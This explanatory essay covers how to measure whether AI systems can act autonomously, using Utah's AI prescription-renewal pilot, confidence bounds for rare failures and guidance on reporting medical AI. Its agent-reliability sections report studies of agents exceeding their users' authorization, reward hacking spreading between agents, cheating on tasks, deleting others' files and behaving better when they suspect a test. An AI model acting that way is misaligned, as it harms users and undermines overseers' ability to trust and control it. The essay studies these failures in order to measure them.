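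The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, describes how a renewal works. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts' records of dispensed drugs and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the request to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

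The software can err by escalating a safe request, which takes up a doctor's time and delays the renewal, or by renewing a drug that has become dangerous, such as a blood thinner after the patient develops a stomach ulcer. To judge whether the software should work alone, the state needs to know how many requests are unsafe and what share of those the software escalates (its sensitivity).

### The study behind the figure

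*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau et al., 2025) analysed 500 consecutive online urgent-care visits from the first week of March 2025. All its authors own shares in Doctronic. The patients' median age was 39, and their most common conditions were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis. Each patient first chatted with the AI, which wrote a note listing possible diagnoses and a plan, and then saw a clinician by video.

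GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, compared the two notes from each visit and rated the treatment plans compatible in 496 of the 500 visits (99.2%). The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and at least one of its top four diagnoses matched in 95.4%.

The clinicians received the AI's note before meeting the patient, and several of their notes in the appendix have only "See intake" where the patient's history should be. Some of the agreement may therefore come from clinicians following the AI. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge this and write that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". They did not follow up with the patients to learn whether either plan worked.

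GPT-4 also counted some important differences as agreement. In one case in the appendix, a woman had a sore throat and her daughter had just been diagnosed with strep. The AI thought a virus was the most likely cause and suggested amoxicillin only if a test confirmed strep. The clinician diagnosed strep and decided to treat it. GPT-4 scored the treatment plans as matching. They may have been broadly compatible, but they differed on whether she should get an antibiotic straight away. That kind of difference matters in a renewal, where the decision is whether the patient gets the drug.

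A physician reviewed 97 visits in which GPT-4 had found that the AI and the clinician gave different top diagnoses. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 visits and the clinician's in 9, couldn't tell which was better in 17, and found that the diagnoses were actually the same in 36. The physician could easily recognize the AI's notes by their style, although Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* (2025) states that the evaluators didn't know which notes came from which source.

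Even without flaws, the study would have been weak evidence about renewals. Someone with influenza has new symptoms to describe, while someone renewing a blood pressure drug may feel well as their kidneys get worse. The study did not estimate how many renewal requests are unsafe or how many of those the AI would escalate. If 8 in 1,000 requests were unsafe, software that approved every request would agree with a perfect doctor 99.2% of the time and catch none of the unsafe requests.

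In its proposal to the state, Doctronic nevertheless cited the 99.2% as evidence of the model's "accuracy". But it recognized that renewals needed their own test, and offered the pilot as that test.

### The pilot's first five months

The state published the first results in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

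For every 1,000 requests, using the first physician's opinion, that gives:

| | Physician agreed with the AI | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| **AI escalated** | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| **Total** | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

On actual renewals, the AI and the first physician agreed about 85% of the time. Software that recommended renewal every time would have agreed with the physicians on 742 requests, or 74%. The AI did better than that, but the pilot's figures are far below 99.2%.

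The published percentages are predictive values, because each is a share of the requests on which the AI made a particular decision. If escalating a request counts as flagging it, the positive predictive value is 69%. The false omission rate, which is the share of unflagged requests that should have been flagged, is 9% if the first physician is right and 3% if only requests that both physicians objected to count as misses.

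The 3% is the more flattering figure, and the review method could only shift the result in the AI's favour. A second physician reviewed the cases that the first had questioned and could side with the AI, but nobody reported a second review of the 91% that the first had approved. If a renewal had needed approval from both physicians, the agreement rate would have been at most 91%. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reasonably points out that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Some of the disagreement is therefore ordinary variation between doctors. But one doctor's willingness to renew without a recent blood test doesn't show that the other was wrong to ask for it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic.

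### Why sensitivity is still unknown

The table seems to give the AI's sensitivity. If the first physician was always right, 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more information, and the AI escalated 193 of them, or 75%. If only the 22 recommendations that both physicians questioned were mistakes, sensitivity rises to 90%.

Both numbers measure how well the AI recognizes requests that need more information, a much larger group than unsafe requests. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, physicians who questioned a renewal wanted things such as confirmatory lab results. Many of those results would presumably have been normal. Suppose granting 10 of the 1,000 requests would have seriously harmed the patient. The AI's sensitivity to unsafe requests would be 100% if all 10 were among the 193 it rightly escalated, and zero if all 10 were among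 the 22 that both physicians questioned. The published percentages would be the same either way. Calculating sensitivity requires knowing how many unsafe requests were in each group.

Some unsafe requests may not appear among the disagreements, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a full health record may contain and a dispensing record doesn't, including kidney and liver tests, a new diagnosis the patient hasn't mentioned, and a hospital's note that it has stopped the drug. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Jaiswal and colleagues wrote that rules "cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If a patient leaves out a fact missing from the dispensing record, the AI may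 recommend renewal, the physician may agree, and the pilot will count the case as a success.

### What the October figures added

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the public broadcaster KUER published it on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Among the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI on 13 that involved safety concerns.

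Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is at most 26%, far below the 72% of cases in which the AI recommended renewal. The two percentages probably have different denominators. Some patients may have given up partway, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that isn't on the list, and the May figures might exclude those requests. If so, the physicians' agreement rate applies only to the remaining requests, and the service helped a much smaller share of the people who tried it than 72% suggests.

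If the 13 disputed renewals were among the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, they made up more than 2% of that group. The percentages in May did not provide this count of probable misses, but sensitivity also depends on how many unsafe requests the AI escalated. It caught half of the unsafe requests if it escalated 13 of them, and 95% if it escalated 247.

Doctronic has said publicly that its results show 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. But in the first phase of the pilot, a physician has to approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, so the absence of adverse events reflects the work of the AI and the physician together. It would be good evidence about the AI alone only if the physicians had approved everything the AI recommended.

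### When the physicians stop checking

The agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews each renewal afterwards, so a mistaken renewal can reach the patient. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Later accounts differ. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the first 250 reviews apply to each class of drug, which would mean many more reviews, and Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check only a 10% sample in the second phase.

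Doctronic's agreement with the state lists the measures it must report in each phase, such as the AI's approval rate and its rate of agreement with physicians, but sets no minimum for either. The state could therefore call 91% agreement with physicians a success or a failure without breaking the terms. Agreement with physicians also isn't a safety target, and an AI that became more willing to renew could raise its approval rate while missing more unsafe requests. Even if none of the first 250 patients came to harm, that would be weak evidence about rare, serious mistakes.

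The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April, recommending that it suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, because doses need adjusting and new side effects and interactions appear. Its chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances had often changed when they came back after six months. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective.

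The state refused the next day. Two officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill, so the programme already met the standard of care. They added that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase, but didn't define the term. Their reply is a good defence of the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's main worry, which is what happens when physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance.

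The state's better argument compares the AI with how prescriptions are already renewed. In its May memorandum, the AI policy office pointed out that clinicians often approve refill requests from a queue, with little individual review of recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the last quantity dispensed without reaching the prescriber. Patients who can't get a renewal may go without their medicine, and the office cites an estimate that failure to take medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If ordinary renewals miss as many unsafe cases as the AI does, suspending the pilot would make medicines harder to get without making patients safer.

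That is the right comparison, but nobody has yet measured both sides of it. The office acknowledged that there is limited data on how carefully clinicians review renewals. It also accepted that the comparison with pharmacists and emergency departments was "not a complete defense" of Doctronic, because those professionals usually meet the patient and can notice things a text chat would miss. The estimate of 125,000 deaths covers every reason for not taking medicine. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, including their cost. Easier renewals would remove only part of that difficulty.

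### Different drugs, different thresholds

In a single agreement rate for 190 drugs, a mistake with an allergy tablet counts as much as a mistake with a blood thinner. The state's memorandum proposed different rules for different drugs. It recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, recent use of drugs such as aspirin, and any planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the patient to a physician. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a recent blood test on file.

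These changes follow the logic of the action threshold, since wrongly renewing one of these drugs could do more harm. The blood test also gives the AI information it would otherwise lack.

Doctronic may move the threshold the other way. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications, after physicians found 31% of the escalations overly cautious. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI policy office, also considers the system too cautious so far, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), though his office has said it isn't rushing to change this. Fewer unnecessary escalations would help patients. But if the company achieved this only by lowering the threshold for renewal, the AI would also approve more unsafe requests, and the physicians would have reviewed a version no longer in use. The same problem would arise if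 Doctronic added new kinds of drug, as Pavelle hopes to do.

Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after the launch. The original agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still open to patients in mid-November 2026. By then, 10 volunteer clinicians were checking Doctronic's figures for the state. Utah had also started further pilots, including one for acne care, and Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported that outside evaluators would take part.

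### An eye test with targets set in advance

US regulators had already approved an autonomous medical AI on a different kind of evidence. In April 2018, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can lead to blindness. A primary care clinic can use it without a specialist to interpret the images. If the software detects more than mild disease, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the clinic retests them in a year.

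Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported the trial behind the decision in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, the type of clinic that would use the software. Before the trial began, they set targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Specialist graders at a separate reading centre determined who had the disease, using more detailed images than the software received. The software achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

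The software would have failed this trial if it had missed a fifth of the patients with the disease, because its sensitivity would have been below the target, however often it agreed with a clinic's own doctors. The graders could also find disease that was invisible in the software's photographs, whereas Utah's reviewers relied on the information the AI had collected. A comparable trial of prescription renewals would give independent physicians each patient's full record and count how many of the unsafe requests the AI had escalated.

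A test that met the targets could still have a low positive predictive value where the disease was less common. Nearly a quarter of the patients in the trial had the disease, so roughly three in four positive results were correct. Amber van der Heijden and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR in a Dutch diabetes programme where, by one grading standard, only about 2% of patients needed a referral. Sensitivity was 91% and specificity 84%, but only 12% of positive results were correct. This can be acceptable for a screening test, because an unnecessary referral leads to an eye examination, while a patient whose disease is missed can lose their sight. By the same reasoning, Utah could tolerate many more unnecessary escalations than the 31% its physicians found, if the system's sensitivity to unsafe renewals were high and properly measured.

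## How much testing can rule out rare, serious failures?

Suppose physicians had reviewed 250 of Utah's AI renewals and found no serious mistake. The true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 1.2%. To see why, let p be the share of cases in which the AI makes a serious mistake. If the cases are independent, the chance that n of them in a row contain no mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can rule out any value of p that would make a clean run very unlikely, and the usual cut-off is 5%. The highest rate the tester can't rule out is therefore the solution of

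(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above 1.2%, a test of 250 cases would find at least one mistake at least 95% of the time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed if none fails | Cases needed if one fails |
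|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

If a wrongful freeze costs $1 million, the bank's agent may freeze no more than about one honest account in a million, so the last row applies. Accepting a lower confidence level reduces the number of test runs needed only slightly. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing software trained by trial and error, calculates that ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 45 runs without a failure at 90% confidence, compared with 59 at 95%.

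A report of zero failures therefore needs to include the number of cases tested. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), for example, describes a system that turns plain English into formal engineering models. The system succeeded in all 604 test cases, and the paper reports a failure rate below about 0.5% for the mix of cases tested. Zeros reported by AI developers are often harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined several and found that one from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, while one from Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used as n in the formula. A "0%" with no number of cases may also have been rounded, since 4 failures in 1,000 is 0% to the nearest whole number.

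When a test does find failures, the true failure rate may be higher or lower than the measured one. Anthropic's permission check missed 9 of 52 overeager actions, or 17%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% range of about 9% to 30%. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the check lets through about 90 to 300 dangerous actions per million actions. The check's false positive rate of 0.4% came from 10,000 tool calls, so its range is much narrower, at about 0.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic therefore measured false positives, which waste a little time, more precisely than missed actions, which can destroy a database. Other developers will usually have the same problem, because dangerous cases are harder to collect than harmless ones.

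### The miles a driverless car would need

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

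| What the test should establish, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than 1.09, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first row uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the death rate per mile. The third row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a 5% improvement, that distance rises to 215 billion miles. Reported crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths, so for crashes the distance in the first row falls to 1.6 million miles, not much more than the 1.3 million Google's cars had already driven. Test-driving could therefore settle whether the cars crashed too often, but deaths were too rare for it to settle whether the cars killed too many people.

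*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The 275 million miles come from the exact formula, so the objection doesn't affect them. It matters little for the other two rows, where the fleet would have nearly 100 deaths, but it does matter for much safer cars. For a car with 80% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles, which must be too low because even a fleet that killed nobody would need 275 million.

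A more basic objection is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. A researcher who had reworked the problem argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, that the useful question is how much safe driving adds to a developer's existing confidence. Suppose a bank's earlier evidence makes it 90% likely that its agent fails seriously in 1 case in 10,000, and 10% likely that it fails in 1 in 100. After 250 clean cases, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of the worse rate from 10% to about 1%. If that probability had started at 50%, it would still be about 8%. But 250 clean cases hardly distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000, because an agent with the higher rate would still have a clean record 78% of the time. The researcher accepted that "strong claims remain hard to prove", and that the result depends heavily on people's prior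 confidence.

### Small errors over many actions

An agent's task may take a hundred steps. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. That chance rises to about 90% if each step is 99.9% reliable, and to about 99% if each step is 99.99% reliable.

This calculation understates the reliability of agents that notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent whose steps are 99% reliable fixes nine errors in ten, its chance of finishing without an uncorrected error rises from 37% to 90%. *LEAF* (2026) tested language models controlling robots on 40 tasks, with three versions of each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 50.0% of first attempts and on 86.7% within three attempts. But in 34 of the 40 tasks, the researchers reset the scene before each retry. An agent that has deleted a customer's records gets no such reset,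 so the ability to recover helps least with the most serious failures.

The calculation also fails when errors are correlated. Suppose an agent gets every step wrong in one job out of 100 and every step right in the others. Its steps are still 99% reliable on average, but 99% of its jobs finish without an error and the other 1% fail completely.

Correlation between agents can make failures more common as well as more clustered. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking (cheating on a task to pass an automatic check) with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour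 cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Testing agents one at a time would miss this, and testing 1,000 agents that share a message board doesn't amount to 1,000 independent trials.

Correlated mistakes also weaken layers of protection. Suppose a dangerous action gets through only if two checks both miss it. In testing, the first check caught all of 1,000 dangerous actions and the second caught all of 2,000. Multiplying the two upper bounds, 0.3% and 0.15%, suggests that fewer than 1 in 200,000 dangerous actions would get past both, but only if the checks make their mistakes independently. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that doesn't need this assumption. It adds the numbers of tests together, so the company can claim only 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The cautious figure is more sensible here because the human testers and the classifier in Anthropic's trial tended to miss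 the same commands.

### Succeeding every time

Researchers use two easily confused measures of success over repeated attempts. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k do. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt, its pass@8 is almost 100% and its pass^8 is 43%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight patches and keep one that works. Pass^k is more relevant for an agent that acts on its own, because each attempt has consequences.

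*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the stricter measure to whether agents finish a task without exceeding their authority. Each of 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and agent software attempted 30 tasks three times. Single runs met the standard 75.7% of the time, and all three runs met it in 63.6% of cases. If failures were independent and equally likely on every run, all three would have met it in only 43% of cases, so the failures must be concentrated in particular pairings of agent and task. This makes them easier to find and avoid, but also means that retrying often won't help.

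It also means that adding new tasks to a test is usually more useful than repeating old ones. For example, Zhang and colleagues compared matched tasks that differed in whether overstepping caused direct harm. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it did and 20.8% when it didn't. If every run is treated as independent, a difference this large would occur by chance 0.2% of the time. When the researchers treated each pair of tasks as one observation, that figure was 12%, too high to count as evidence of a difference.

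*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues for measuring reliability separately from average success, as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear reactors. It divides reliability into consistency (whether repeated runs agree), robustness (whether performance stays steady when conditions change), predictability (whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad its failures are). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world, and notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

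### Finishing the task and staying within bounds

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured two things separately: whether an agent completed its task and whether it did only what the user had authorized. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had done something its user hadn't authorized. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum under the user's name. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three kinds of agent software.

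| | Stayed within authority | Exceeded authority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Completed the task** | 5,118 | 1,209 | 6,327 |
| **Did not complete it** | 431 | 106 | 537 |
| **Total** | 5,549 | 1,315 | 6,864 |

Agents completed 92% of the runs and exceeded their authority in 19.2%. They overstepped at almost the same rate whether they finished the task (19.1%) or not (19.7%), so a completion score doesn't help predict overstepping. Across the 24 combinations, the overstepping rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% and did not correlate with the completion rate. More reasoning didn't change the overstepping rate overall either.

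The 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use, because the tasks came from situations that had already led agents astray and the researchers deliberately left the forbidden action possible. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), on the blog SmarterArticles, notes that nobody has a count for ordinary work. The 19.2% may also leave out some violations, since the researchers looked only for those they had listed for each task.

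Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% when they did not. This difference should be interpreted cautiously because in 214 of the 313 overstepping runs where the agent asked the user anything, it did so only after the first violation, too late to prevent it.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

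A gap that wide is far more than chance could explain, and it should affect which model a company buys. But the tracker can't show that the best models are safe enough to run unsupervised. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would get the same 4% score as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would see far more cheating from the first model.

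### Why a test may not match real use

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for cases like those in the test. Suppose a bank checks 250 account freezes and finds no serious mistakes, but only 10 of them involved business accounts. The failure rate for business accounts could still be as high as 26%. The email agent that deleted a Meta researcher's messages had behaved well for weeks on a much smaller test inbox.

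Testers also miss failures. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to check its evaluations for cheating, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Human reviewers can be much worse. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the people checking the bank's 250 freezes caught serious mistakes at that rate and found none, the failure rate could still be up to about 9%.

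A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Suppose an agent recognizes 90% of test cases as artificial and is always careful in those. In a test of 1,000 cases, only the other 100 would provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. If it made no mistakes, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3% instead of 0.3%. Adding more cases of the same kind would lower the bound slowly, and the tester usually doesn't know how many cases the agent recognized. More realistic tests reduce the problem, and using real cases largely avoids it. For example, the bank could have the agent process live accounts in the normal way while its software holds back the freezes.

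### Gathering the evidence in stages

The natural reply is that careful use can supply the evidence that testing can't. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommended pilot studies and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. RAND, Kalra's employer, later argued in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* that wider use would bring more miles of driving and faster improvements in safety. A staged release supplies the real mix of cases in numbers that no laboratory can match, and people benefit from the system in the meantime.

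Serious failures can occur while the deployer is collecting this evidence. After n clean cases, the upper bound on the serious failure rate is 3/n, so another n cases should contain no more than about three such failures on average. A bank could start with 250 cases and double the total seven times, to 32,000, which is enough to rule out a rate above about 1 in 10,000 if every case is clean. Each doubling would risk up to about three serious failures. That risk may be acceptable if a failure means compensating a customer. But if a single failure could bankrupt the bank, a staged release can't justify autonomy, because that failure could happen during the release. The bank would first have to limit the damage that one action can do.

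A staged release also produces good evidence only if the deployer checks a random sample of everything the agent did, including the cases it left alone. Collections of incidents are no substitute. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. It shows what can go wrong, but nobody knows how many other runs had no such incident. The size of the sample limits what the deployer can conclude, however many cases the agent handles. If the bank checks a random 5% of 10,000 actions and finds no serious failure, there could still be about 60 among the 10,000.

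The deployer also needs to record how bad each failure was, on a scale fixed in advance. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, applies such a scale to 3,607 user-reported incidents, ranging from "negligible" to "severe", which covers irreversible or critical harm. A language model labelled 3.4% of them severe and 79% negligible or minor. These proportions come from unverified public posts, so they may not hold elsewhere. But if they did, a pilot with 50 failures would include fewer than two severe ones on average, and the total number of failures could easily fall while the number of severe ones rose.

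Finally, the deployer needs a rule for when to suspend the agent, because without one managers can explain away each failure. Suppose the bank will accept one serious failure in 1,000 actions, and suspends the agent at the third serious failure in a stage of 1,000 reviewed actions. An agent that fails at exactly the accepted rate would have an 8% chance of being suspended, and one that fails ten times as often would almost certainly be suspended.

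A rule for declaring success matters just as much. An agent that fails in 1.5% of cases has only a 2% chance of getting through 250 cases without a failure. But if its developer runs the test up to ten times, making a minor and ineffective change after each failed test, the chance of passing at least once is 21%. The developer could then falsely report a failure rate below 1.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It calculates an upper bound on the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure, and the bound remains valid whenever the tester decides to stop. The researchers checked the method by repeatedly sampling from 4,961 recorded coding sessions for which they already knew the answer. With this method, a tester can watch the results as they arrive but still has to count the bad runs.

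Model updates limit how much evidence can build up. If a bank reviews 1,000 actions a month and replaces the model every three months, it never has more than 3,000 reviewed actions for any one version. Even a perfect record would only just rule out a serious failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but not a lower one. Some evidence about the old version may apply to the new one, but the bank would need a reason to think the update hadn't changed the relevant behaviour.

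## What should be reported instead of accuracy?

A report on an agent needs two contributors, because no single organization has all the facts needed to decide whether the agent should act alone. The evaluator, who may be the developer or an outside tester, can count the agent's errors on thousands of cases but doesn't know how common fraud is at a particular bank or how much a frozen account harms its customers. The bank can find out both, but rarely has enough investigated accounts to run a large test.

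| Figure | Who supplies it | What it is needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate and false positive rate at the threshold in use | Evaluator | Every figure about the agent's actions |
| Error rates at other thresholds, or a risk-coverage curve | Evaluator | Choosing a better threshold |
| Calibration | Evaluator | Applying a threshold to stated probabilities |
| Base rate | Deployer | PPV and false omission rate |
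| Cost of each kind of error | Deployer | Action threshold and expected cost |
| Share of actions that nobody can undo | Deployer | Rate of serious harm |
| Cost and accuracy of human reviewers | Deployer | Comparison with human approval |

The evaluator should give counts as well as percentages. A miss rate of 1% has a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 5.4% if it comes from 1 missed fraud out of 100, but 0.8% to 1.2% if it comes from 100 out of 10,000.

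An evaluator shouldn't quote a PPV unless the test has the same mix of cases as the deployment. Suppose the evaluator tests the account-freezing agent on 10,000 fraudulent and 10,000 honest accounts, pooled from several banks. The agent freezes 9,900 of the fraudulent accounts and 100 of the honest ones, so its PPV on the test is 99%. At the bank, where fraud is much rarer, its PPV is 9%. For the same reason, probabilities that are well calibrated on the test are wrong at the bank, where an account that the agent rates 99% likely to be fraudulent has only a 9% chance of being so. The bank can correct for this only if the evaluator states the base rate for which the probabilities hold.

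The bank can use the error rates and its own base rate to calculate the PPV and the false omission rate. With the costs as well, it can calculate the expected cost, which is $2,008 per 1,000 accounts for the agent and $1,000 for doing nothing.

An average cost can hide a few very bad outcomes, so the report should also include the rate of serious harm. Suppose 1 wrongful freeze in 1,000 does lasting damage, such as making a customer lose a house purchase. The agent then causes about 10 serious harms per million accounts it examines, or about 910 per million accounts it freezes. A vendor who quotes the first figure without its denominator makes the agent look about 90 times safer than the second figure does.

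### Net benefit

Medical researchers combine error rates and the harm errors do in a figure called *net benefit*. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a method based on net benefit for judging prediction models by their clinical consequences, using only the models' test data.

Net benefit follows from the costs of the two errors. Compared with never acting, each true positive saves M, the cost of a missed action, and each false positive adds U, the cost of an unwarranted one. Over n cases, the average saving is

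(true positives × M − false positives × U) ÷ n

Dividing by M expresses the saving in true positives:

net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × (U ÷ M)

The action threshold t is U ÷ (U + M), so U ÷ M equals t ÷ (1 − t), the odds at the threshold. Anyone who can state a threshold can therefore calculate net benefit without assigning a value to either error.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare this to a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. True positives are the income, false positives are the expenses, and the threshold odds are the exchange rate between them.

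For the account-freezing agent, t is 1/6 and the odds are 0.2. Its net benefit is 0.00099 − 0.00999 × 0.2, or about −0.001. The bank would do better to freeze nothing, which has a net benefit of zero. Multiplying the unrounded figure by a million accounts and $1,000 per fraud gives a loss of $1,008,000, which is the difference between the agent's total cost and the cost of doing nothing. At the stricter threshold, where the agent catches 883 frauds and freezes 265 honest accounts, the net benefit is 0.00083, a saving of $830,000.

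A *decision curve* plots a model's net benefit against the threshold, alongside lines for acting on everyone and acting on no one. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a model beats acting on no one exactly when its PPV is above the threshold, and beats acting on everyone exactly when its false omission rate is below the threshold. An agent that returns only yes or no is therefore better than both blanket policies when the threshold lies between its false omission rate and its PPV. For the account-freezing agent, that range is 0.001% to 9%, and the bank's threshold of 16.7% is above it.

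Hoessly also rewrites net benefit as the share of cases flagged, multiplied by (PPV − t) ÷ (1 − t). The share matters because an agent can have a high PPV but flag too few cases to be of much use. An agent that froze only 10 accounts, 9 of them fraudulent, would have a PPV of 90% but save the bank only $8,800 out of a possible $1 million.

### Guidance for medical AI

The most thorough guidance on reporting comes from medicine. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 performance measures and recommends a core set of four: the area under the ROC curve, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the model's probabilities for patients with and without the condition. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial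 intelligence models* (2025), recommends the same four.

Accuracy is generally not a *proper* measure, meaning one on which the correct probabilities give the best expected score. It is proper only when the decision threshold is 50%. At any other threshold, a model can score higher on accuracy with wrong probabilities than with correct ones.

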